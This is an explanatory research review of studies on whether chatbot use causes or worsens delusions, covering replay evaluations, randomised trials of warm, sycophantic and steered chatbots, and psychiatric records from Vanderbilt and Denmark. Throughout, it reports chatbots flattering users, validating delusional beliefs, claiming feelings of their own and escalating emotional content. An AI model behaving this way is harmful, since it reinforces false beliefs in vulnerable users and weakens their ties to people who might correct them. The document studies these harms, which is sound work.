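Researchers can experiment on how chatbots respond to users without putting anyone at risk. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the donated logs and had newer models write the next reply. The researchers scored each new reply but did not add it to the conversation, so every model replied to the same messages.

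GPT-5.4's replies were delusional 15.6% of the time, compared with about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. The original replies were delusional 86.2% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately chosen harmful conversations. Most of the original replies whose model is known came from GPT-4o, yet when the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same material, its rate was only 50.3%. They suggest the original chatbots may also have had stored memories or hidden instructions that the rerun left out.

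GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies also rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 earlier messages the researchers added, even after they accounted for how often the earlier replies had been delusional. One weakness is that the tests with more context used a different mix of conversations, because only long conversations have hundreds of earlier messages to add.

These results support the claim that a delusional conversation makes further delusional replies more likely. They also show that such replies are avoidable, since some models respond very differently to the same user. But the users' messages were fixed in advance, so a replay cannot show what a user would have written after a more sceptical reply. It therefore cannot settle the dispute over the chatbot's influence on the user.

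Mehta and colleagues think the best way to find out is an experiment that changes the chatbot's behaviour. They did not run one because it would be unethical to provoke long delusional episodes. Milder outcomes are easier to test. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, compared people who used different chatbots for three weeks with a group that used none.

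### Logs from heavy users who stayed well

Logs from heavy users without delusions would provide the missing comparison group. Researchers could match each of the 19 people with someone who sent a similar number of messages to the same model about similar subjects. For the user who believed they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, a good match would be an amateur mathematician who also spent months working on a theory with GPT-4o but remained open to correction.

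If chatbots praised far-fetched ideas from unaffected users as often as those from affected users, praise alone could not explain who became delusional. Researchers would then need to check whether the unaffected users became more convinced after such replies. If they did not, the affected users were probably more susceptible. If chatbots praised the unaffected users less, the difference in replies might explain who became delusional, but the unaffected users might also have proposed fewer far-fetched ideas. Researchers would therefore have to compare replies to similar messages, preferably from the months before anyone showed signs of a delusion.

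Such logs would also test the statistical model. If the model estimated that the chatbot strongly influenced people who were only writing fiction, the result would probably reflect the topic or labelling mistakes. The causal explanation would be more convincing if the influence appeared only in people who became delusional, but an unrecorded illness could still be responsible.

People who haven't been harmed have little reason to donate their logs, so researchers may need the chatbot companies' help. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

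## Dose-response evidence and multi-week trials

The donated logs came from people who had reportedly come to harm, so they can't show whether people who use chatbots more are at greater risk. Testing that requires comparing people who received different doses. A dose can be the amount of use or the strength of a chatbot trait, and the two may have different effects. Ten hours with a blunt chatbot may have less effect than one hour with a flattering one.

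### Linear, threshold and peaked curves

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the dose. On a linear curve, each extra unit of dose adds the same amount to the effect. On a threshold curve, there is no effect until the dose passes a certain level. On a peaked curve, the effect rises up to a middle dose and then falls.

Suppose researchers can set a chatbot's flattery anywhere from 0 to 4 and measure how many points it adds to a user's conviction in a month. These three curves are invented:

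linear: rise = 2 × dose

threshold: rise = 0 up to a dose of 2, then 4 × (dose − 2)

peaked: rise = 8 × dose − 2 × dose²

| Dose of flattery | Linear | Threshold | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the threshold curve were true, a trial comparing only doses 0 and 1 would show no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe. A trial comparing only doses 0 and 4 would show no effect if the peaked curve were true, and it could not distinguish a linear curve from a threshold one. Researchers therefore need to test several doses, and they can't assume that a result at low doses holds at high ones.

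The effect of hours of use could have a threshold, since an extra half-hour in the evening may change little while an extra four hours cuts into sleep. The effect of flattery could plausibly peak and then decline, because people may stop trusting a chatbot that flatters them too much, as the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' model did.

### Chosen and assigned doses

Selection alone can make risk rise with use, as the earlier example of 100,000 users showed. Such a rise is therefore weaker evidence of causation when people choose how much they use a chatbot than when researchers assign the amount at random, because random assignment rules out selection.

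Even in a randomised trial, some comparisons are not randomised. For example, researchers might ask everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day and randomly give half of them a chatbot that speaks. The comparison between speech and text is randomised, but participants choose how much longer to chat. A few will chat for 25 minutes a day, perhaps because they have nobody else to talk to. Comparing them with the five-minute users has the same weakness as a survey, because the two groups may have differed before the trial.

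### Heavy users of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT looked for a dose-response gradient among users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. They compared a random sample of these users with "power users", who had each ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Software checked more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names, and no one read them.

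Power users' conversations tended to show these signs more often, in some cases more than twice as often, but a small minority of power users accounted for much of the difference. Most showed most of the signs rarely or never, while a few showed some of them in over half of their conversations. The software also classified each conversation as a whole, and a long conversation is more likely to contain an affectionate remark than a short one.

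The two groups differed less in their self-reports. Of the 4,076 survey respondents, 1,743 were power users, who were only slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend.

Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 power users over three months. For those with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed each sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's rose. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use steadily increases these signs in most people. But people joined the power-user group on a day of unusually heavy use, so some decline afterwards was likely whatever the chatbot did. For the few whose emotional signs increased, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives caused the increase.

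The study measured emotional involvement, which a person can have without any false belief. A user who calls ChatGPT a friend and tells it about a divorce would trigger several of the classifiers, but a user who calmly discusses a delusion about a secret mission might trigger none.

### Delusional ideas and compulsive use

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which surveys people around the world about AI, did measure delusional ideas. Its *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* draws partly on a survey of 1,055 people, who completed the Peters Delusions Inventory and a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use. People with more delusional ideas also showed more signs of compulsive use (r = 0.45) and were more likely to hide their use from family and therapists (r = 0.42) and to see AI as something that can sense or perceive them (r = 0.52).

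A correlation of 0.45 is fairly strong for survey research, and means that the two scores share about 20% of their variation (0.45 squared). But it doesn't show a gradient in the amount of use, because one of the scores measures problematic use. As in the studies of gaming, a high score for problematic use may partly result from the person's beliefs. CIP also calculated scores for hours and frequency of personal use, but its published findings on delusional ideas concern compulsion, secrecy and how people see the chatbot.

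A correlation also can't show the shape of the dose-response curve, because it measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. The correlation could still be 0.45 even if compulsive use mattered only above some level.

Another finding suggests that beliefs affect use. People with more delusional ideas were more likely to turn to AI to validate beliefs that the people around them had dismissed (r = 0.37). These people already hold the belief and then look for a chatbot that will agree. The chatbot may then strengthen the belief, as the feedback loop requires, but a survey taken only once per person cannot show that. CIP describes users as increasingly likely to hide their use as they become more dependent, although it did not follow anyone over time.

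When the survey also asked people how AI affected their important beliefs, 44.5% thought it made them more certain and 4.8% thought it made them doubt those beliefs. For social media, the figures were 38.5% and 13.9%. These answers fit the worry that chatbots seldom challenge their users. But people are often wrong about what has influenced them, and becoming more certain of a true belief is harmless.

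### Four weeks of voice or text

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that OpenAI and MIT designed to go with the usage study. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person a daily personal question (such as what they were most grateful for), a daily impersonal question or a free choice of topic. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people.

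Participants who chose to use the chatbot for longer each day reported more loneliness at the end of the study (regression coefficient 0.03), less socialising (−0.05), more emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.10) and more problematic use of it (0.04), after adjustment for their starting levels. All four associations were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

Phang and colleagues divided the same participants into tenths by total use. Socialising fell and dependence rose significantly in the highest tenths. A linear effect could produce this apparent threshold, because most people did little more than the required five minutes. The lower tenths therefore had almost the same dose, so a linear effect would produce little difference in their outcomes.

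The trial assigned the type of chatbot and the topic at random, but participants chose how many extra minutes to use it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier by the fourth, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for this. The researchers also took the starting scores for dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so those scores already include any effect of that week's use.

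Fang and colleagues first reported, in their March 2025 version, that the assigned type of chatbot mattered too. After adjusting for daily minutes of use, they found that participants who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. But the type of chatbot also affected daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for the professional voice and 6.16 for the expressive voice.

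Adjusting for a variable that the assigned condition has changed can undo the benefit of randomisation. Suppose an expressive voice leads all sorts of people to chat for ten minutes, while only the loneliest people type for that long. Comparing ten-minute users would then mean comparing ordinary voice users with lonely text users, and the voice would seem to protect against loneliness. A revised version of the paper, with "Extended" in its title, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions, which is the safer conclusion.

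This null result does not show that chatbot use is harmless, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. For the same reason, the season or the experience of being in a study could explain why loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample. Also, only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial.

### Five strengths of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to a drug trial by setting the dose themselves. The dose was how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user.

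A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can add another list, called a steering vector, at one point in the model to push its replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector for relationship-seeking and multiplied it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. At 1, the chatbot was warm and joking, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally. Users could not easily talk it out of its assigned style, whereas they often could when the researchers set the style with written instructions.

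In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to have one 5-to-10-minute conversation with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned the subject (emotional matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 finished.

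The differences below are between people who had a warm chatbot (0.5 or 1) and people who had a cold one (−0.5 or −1), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 | Peaked |
| Felt understood by the chatbot | 10.34 | Peaked |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 | Peaked |
| Sees the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 | Peaked |
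| AI seems conscious | 11.01 | Curved |
| AI is conscious | 4.93 | Linear |

Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was weaker at 1, perhaps because people found the warmest chatbot excessive or false. The peak may matter in practice, because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28, between the normal setting and the peak.

The trial also shows how a two-group comparison can hide an effect. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but they were also fairly common with the coldest chatbot. The researchers therefore found no difference when they compared the average for all the warm chatbots with the average for all the cold ones.

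On average, people found the warm chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed but grew more attached to them, becoming sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person developed this pattern. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor its memory had a detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

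### Belief that AI is conscious

The result closest to delusions is about belief in AI consciousness. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI is actually conscious and self-aware, has emotions, and feels pain when insulted or pleasure when thanked, then averaged the answers into one score. People who had talked to warm chatbots for a month scored 4.93 points higher than those who had talked to cold ones, and scores rose linearly with the strength of the steering.

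This is the best evidence so far that a larger dose of a chatbot trait has a larger effect on what people believe. The researchers assigned doses at random, so people who already believed in conscious machines could not choose the warmer chatbots.

The 4.93 points are a difference between groups. Participants answered these questions only at the end of the trial, so the figure does not show how far anyone's belief moved. Warm chatbots may have strengthened the belief that AI is conscious, cold ones may have weakened it, or both. Most participants ended the trial thinking that AI is not conscious.

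To test whether repetition matters, Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people a single conversation with the same kind of chatbot. When questioned about a month later, the warm and cold groups differed by only 0.88 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.403).

One significant result and one non-significant result do not by themselves prove that two effects differ. In this case they probably do. The published p-values imply a standard error of at most about 1.05 points for the single conversation and 1.5 points for the month of conversations. The standard error of the gap between the two effects is then at most:

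√(1.05² + 1.5²) = 1.83 points

The gap is 4.93 − 0.88 = 4.05 points, or at least 2.2 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is harder to tell whether repetition caused the gap. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, although both groups came from the same pool of volunteers. They also questioned the month-long group in the same session as its last conversation, but questioned the single-conversation group about a month after its only one. A single conversation may have shifted beliefs just as much at first, with the shift fading before anyone measured it. If so, the gap would be better evidence of how long an effect lasts than of how it builds up. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have questioned the single-conversation group straight away, or questioned the month-long group again a month after the trial.

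The steering changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In tests on standard questions, the model gave sycophantic answers 36.9% of the time at a steering strength of −1.5 and 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths. People who had the warm chatbots therefore probably received both more agreement and more friendliness, and either could have affected their beliefs. The warm chatbots also claimed to have feelings, which is direct (if poor) evidence on the question participants later answered. Being influenced by such a claim is a simpler process than the feedback loop, in which the chatbot builds on the user's idea.

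Participants easily noticed the chatbot's memory, and it made AI seem more conscious to them (by 4.53 points), but it did little to increase attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. Researchers randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that knew nothing about them. Participants talked with it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. How close they felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on how many days they had used it than on what it knew about them.

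That is weak evidence against the idea that memory drives escalation. But the memories in both trials were of ordinary worries and opinions. A chatbot that remembers a user's belief that they are a prophet could have a much larger effect than one that remembers the user's arguments with their sister.

### Three weeks of sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, includes the most direct test of repeated flattery. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long.

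Participants chose from 16 topics in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot supported their views. The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second round of processing removed any praise left in its replies. The challenging one looked for flaws in their reasoning.

Before and after the three weeks, participants rated themselves against the average person, which gives a test of whether flattery inflates people's opinion of themselves. Afterwards, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves barely higher than people with the neutral one (d = 0.06, p = 0.263). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate average effect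 is unlikely. People with the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves slightly more favourably against specific people in their lives, but this difference could also be due to chance (d = 0.11, p = 0.080).

After each conversation, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks.

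This complicates the earlier single-session experiments, in which sycophantic replies made people more sure of themselves. In Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined conflicts, for example, the comparison reply sided with the majority against the participant. Being contradicted may explain some of the difference, so praise may have added less than it seemed. Batista and Griffiths found that people's confidence rose with a default chatbot that nobody had told to flatter them. If lack of challenge matters most, a chatbot could leave a false belief in place without being unusually flattering.

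The clearest harm was that people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their contact with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20, p = 0.022). By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. If this shift continued for months, a user might stop hearing from the people most likely to question an odd idea. Participants spent as much time with others as before, so there is no sign of that so far.

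Ibrahim and colleagues deleted the chatbot's memory after every conversation, and participants chose from a range of topics. The chatbot therefore could not bring back an idea from Monday's conversation as already accepted in Thursday's. Twelve short conversations about different dilemmas are more like twelve first sessions than three weeks of work on one theory. Participants still felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, so some effects can build up even when the chatbot remembers nothing.

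The effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, though these traits could plausibly make someone more vulnerable to flattery. The researchers did not test whether people with early symptoms of psychosis reacted differently.

### A study that measured grandiosity

No published multi-week randomised trial appears to have measured delusional ideas. The nearest is an uncontrolled study with a single question about grandiosity. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, for four weeks. At the start and end, users rated a statement from a questionnaire about psychotic experiences, "I have special abilities that others do not", from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

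The average went from 2.19 to 2.18 (d = −0.02, p = 0.477). The published figures imply that it cannot plausibly have risen by more than about 0.03 points, which is reassuring about the typical user. But a few severe cases could leave the average almost unchanged. If 1% of users, about 13 people, had gone from the lowest answer to the highest and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 points, which is near the limit of what the study could rule out.

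The starting average is slightly above 2, the score for "somewhat". A good singer might reasonably choose that answer, so the question probably measures ordinary self-confidence as well as grandiosity. Users answered the first questionnaire after their first session, so the study would have missed any immediate effect.

Measured by logged time, these people had a far larger dose than participants in the trials. The median user logged about 39 hours in four weeks, but the median number of messages was 510, or roughly one every four and a half minutes, so some of that time was probably idle. The analysis included only people who answered the week-four questionnaire, so it would have missed a user who became manic in the second week and stopped answering. The people included had also used Ash more than its users generally do.

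Van Swearingen and colleagues tested whether people who used Ash more had better sleep, satisfaction with life and relationships, but they did not publish the same test for grandiosity. They could use their data to check whether the heaviest users' grandiosity scores rose while other people's fell. But people chose how much to use Ash and the study had no comparison group, so that pattern would not establish that heavier use caused the rise. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the other two have received payment or funding from it. Ash's makers trained it on psychotherapy material and added safeguards, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot.

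### How far the trials are from the reported cases

The trials gave people very little chatbot use by comparison with the cases that prompted the concern.

| Study | Time with the chatbot | Outcome closest to a grandiose or delusional belief |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | About 2.5 hours over four weeks, on average | None |
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | About 1.7 to 3.3 hours over four weeks | Belief that AI is conscious |
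| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns over three weeks | Rating oneself above the average person |
| Akbulut and colleagues | About 1.3 to 1.7 hours over five days | None among the main questions |
| Van Swearingen and colleagues | Median of 39 logged hours over four weeks | One question about special abilities |

Even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about 13 hours with ChatGPT over four weeks, less than Eugene Torres reportedly spent on some single days. If harm begins only after many hours or several nights without sleep, none of the randomised trials reached the threshold. A linear dose-response curve in the trials would not justify extending their results to such heavy use either, because nobody has measured the effects at that level.

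A longer trial would have to account for people changing how much they use the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that more intense users of Character.AI were more likely to be using it about a year later (odds ratio 1.97, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.66). Even if researchers assigned doses at random, after a few months the heavy users would be mostly people who wanted to use the chatbot heavily. Researchers can preserve the random comparison by analysing people in the groups they were assigned to, regardless of how much they went on to use the chatbot.

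Some trials have used better comparison groups and followed people after the chatbot use ended. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used the companion app Replika for 21 days with people who played word games for the same period. Four weeks later, those who had finished were questioned again. Because the comparison group also had a daily task, the two groups differed less apart from the chatbot. The follow-up can show whether an effect lasts. This trial, too, measured social life and how human the chatbot seemed, but not delusions.

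Researchers also have to protect their participants, and doing so can remove the chatbot behaviour that might cause harm. In a pilot for their trial, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the chatbot intensifying the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. The change was right for the participants, but it means the trial provides little evidence about the effects of a chatbot that does escalate.

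The samples were also too small to detect a rare outcome. Suppose researchers interviewed all 1,820 people who finished the trial of warm and cold chatbots and found no new delusions. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest risk compatible with no cases is about 3 divided by the number of people:

3 / 1,820 = 0.16%, or about 1 in 600

Even a perfect result would not rule out a risk of 1 in 600 over a month. The participants were also members of the general public, only a minority of whom have early symptoms of psychosis. If chatbots mainly harm that minority, averaging across all participants would dilute the effect.

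A person can come to think AI consciousness more likely without becoming delusional, even though belief in it was a theme in 46.1% of the cases with delusions in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, and a person who goes from "almost certainly not" to "probably not" has not lost touch with reality. A woman who believes that her chatbot is conscious and has chosen her to free it holds a very different belief, even if both would raise the same score. The finding that warm chatbots shift opinions about consciousness therefore shows that people's beliefs respond to the dose, but not that the response includes the conviction, personal meaning and resistance to evidence that make a delusion.

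A trial could use a more specific questionnaire. Buck and Maheux's 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI separated people at elevated risk of psychosis from others fairly well (average scores of 36.2 and 26.4, d = 0.84). But among people at low risk, the scores correlated only weakly with distress from psychosis-like symptoms (r = 0.11, compared with 0.28 among people at elevated risk). In a trial with healthy volunteers, a chatbot could therefore raise these scores by changing their opinions of AI without bringing anyone closer to psychosis.

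## How often it is recorded, and in whom

Clinical records cover far more people than the trials did, including those who became ill enough to need treatment. They also contain some evidence on whether most of the people affected were ill beforehand.

Clinicians have different impressions of how common such cases are. John Torous expected a wave of patients at his Boston clinic, but it never came, according to the Harvard Gazette. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, which led them to search their records, according to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026).

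### The Vanderbilt records

Bergson and colleagues searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers read the notes, discarded accidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups. In the AI psychosis group, the researchers judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse. A second group had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and a third had used AI for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

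| | AI psychosis | Delusions about AI, no recorded use | Neutral use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis make up 0.013% of the 215,712 patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The medical centre saw roughly one new case every six weeks, so a psychiatrist could easily work there for years without seeing one. The share among patients with psychosis must be higher, because the total includes people treated for anxiety, depression and other conditions. If 5% of all patients had a psychotic disorder, for example, the share among those with psychosis would be about 1 in 385.

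Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. One of them, Julia Sheffield, told Psychiatric News that these patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. But wanting answers is also a reason to use a chatbot more, so her explanation is consistent with the illness increasing chatbot use as well as with chatbot use worsening the illness.

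The high share of first episodes could also have other causes. Patients with AI psychosis were younger than those who had delusions about AI without recorded use, and young people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be in a first episode. Patients with neutral use were about the same age as those with AI psychosis, but patients who have been in treatment for years have more appointments at which neutral use can be recorded, which could lower the share of first episodes in that group. The estimates are also imprecise because the numbers are small. The odds of being in a first episode were about 3.9 times as high in the AI psychosis group as in the group with delusions about AI, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 12.

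### First episodes in people with a psychiatric history

People in a first psychotic episode may have had other mental health problems before it. In the AI psychosis group, 17 of the 28 patients were in a first episode and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients had such a history. Some of them may have received their first prescription for the episode itself, but at least five of the 17 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Most of the 28 therefore seem to have had some earlier mental health problem.

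Bergson and colleagues also judged which role the chatbot had played. They classed it as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), an object in six (21%), a catalyst in three (11%) and a co-author in none. One case fitted none of the roles. With so few patients, the true share of catalyst cases in such a group could be anywhere from about 2% to 28%.

The definition also partly explains why there were so few catalysts. Bergson and colleagues used the term only for previously healthy people, and just three of the 28 had no history of psychiatric medication. Suppose a chatbot causes a first psychotic episode in a woman who once took medication for anxiety. A rater who follows the definition strictly could not call the chatbot a catalyst. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against the idea that chatbots can bring on psychosis in people who have never had it.

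### The Danish records

Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of a psychiatric service that covers about 1.4 million people in central Denmark. Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, describes 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, and that the researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT suggested when asked.

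The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers read each note independently. Of the 38 patients with possible harm, 11 had worsening delusions, the most common problem. Six had worsening suicidal thoughts or had asked a chatbot about methods of self-injury, and five had used one to count calories in a way that worsened an eating disorder. A few others had worsening mania or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

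Eleven patients out of 54,000 is 0.02%, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Both figures depend on how often clinicians write down that a patient uses a chatbot, so their similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems. The number of Danish notes describing possible harm rose over time, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He still regards the recorded cases as "the tip of the iceberg".

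### What keyword searches miss

Only 126 of the Danish patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned a chatbot. Far more must have used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German clinic, cites surveys of the public and of chatbot users in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, and notes that such estimates are largely absent for patients. If only 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 2,700 people, fewer than one in twenty of whom had a note mentioning it.

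Danish clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search found mainly patients who had brought them up. The search could also miss patients who named a different product, such as Gemini. Even when clinicians know that a patient uses a chatbot, they may not know what the conversations are about, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models. For example, a note might record that a man uses ChatGPT, but not that he uses it to decode messages he believes come from a satellite.

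Clinicians are also more likely to mention a chatbot when something has gone wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients use chatbots, and 20 of those users get worse as a result. If clinicians mention the chatbot in the notes of 10 of the 20 harmed users but only 9 of the other 180, a keyword search would find 19 users, 10 of whom were harmed.

| | True figure | Figure from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
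| Chatbot users harmed | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |

The same search would therefore understate how common harm is among all patients and greatly overstate how common it is among chatbot users. So the Danish study does not show that chatbots harm 38 of every 126 patients who use them.

Asking every patient about AI use would reduce both errors. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* sets out a structured way to ask how and why a patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, how well they can tell what is real, what risks they face, and how well they are functioning. If clinicians recorded the answers for everyone, the notes would also include users who stayed well.

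### Reports from users and their families

Psychiatric records leave out people who never see a psychiatrist, but some of these people may be described in the 185 reports analysed in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026). The Human Line Project collected the reports through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. In 95 of them, people described harm they had experienced themselves, and in the other 90 a relative, partner or someone else described harm that another person had experienced.

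Pairs of raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 of the reports (55.1%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones. The researchers suggest that grandiose beliefs may have been more common because chatbots flatter their users. Another possible reason is that people who feel persecuted are less willing to describe their beliefs to strangers on a website.

The raters recorded intensive use in 42 reports (22.7%), meaning use during most waking hours or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. The other reports may also include intensive users, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about hours and the raters could record intensive use only when someone mentioned it.

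First-hand and second-hand accounts differed widely.

| | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Apparent first mental illness of its kind | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

Someone with a delusion may not recognise it, which would make delusions less common in first-hand accounts. Families may also be more likely to write in about severe cases. The form asked relatives directly whether the person had withdrawn from others, which may explain part of the difference in isolation.

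The last row is misleading because the second-hand form had no question about earlier diagnoses. Combining the two groups gives 32.4%, which is almost certainly too low. The first-hand figure of 54.7% is a better guide to how many people had a psychiatric history, though only 8.4% reported an earlier psychotic disorder.

Raters thought that 83 of the reports (44.9%) described a new mental illness and only 21 (11.4%) described the worsening of an old one. This does not necessarily contradict the Vanderbilt study, because a person with a history of depression can develop a first psychosis, which would count as a new illness. The raters also often disagreed about which illnesses were new (Cohen's kappa was 0.35).

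Both sources suggest that many affected people had earlier psychiatric problems but fewer had been psychotic before. Neither can show that a psychiatric history makes harm more likely, because Vanderbilt's patients had all come to a mental health service and the people who wrote to the Human Line Project had chosen to do so. If 55% of heavy users who came to no harm also had a diagnosis, the 54.7% figure would not be evidence that people with a diagnosis are more vulnerable.

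### OpenAI's weekly estimate

A chatbot company can look for warning signs in its users' conversations, including those of users who never see a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*).

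This October 2025 estimate appears to be the latest. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentage. If the percentage had stayed the same, that would be about 630,000 people.

The estimate counts people who show signs of illness, whatever the cause. People with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder use ChatGPT, and some would be psychotic or manic in any given week even without it. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many of these users would have shown the same signs if they had never used a chatbot. They would also need to follow people over time, because a weekly figure does not show whether the same users appear every week or different ones do.

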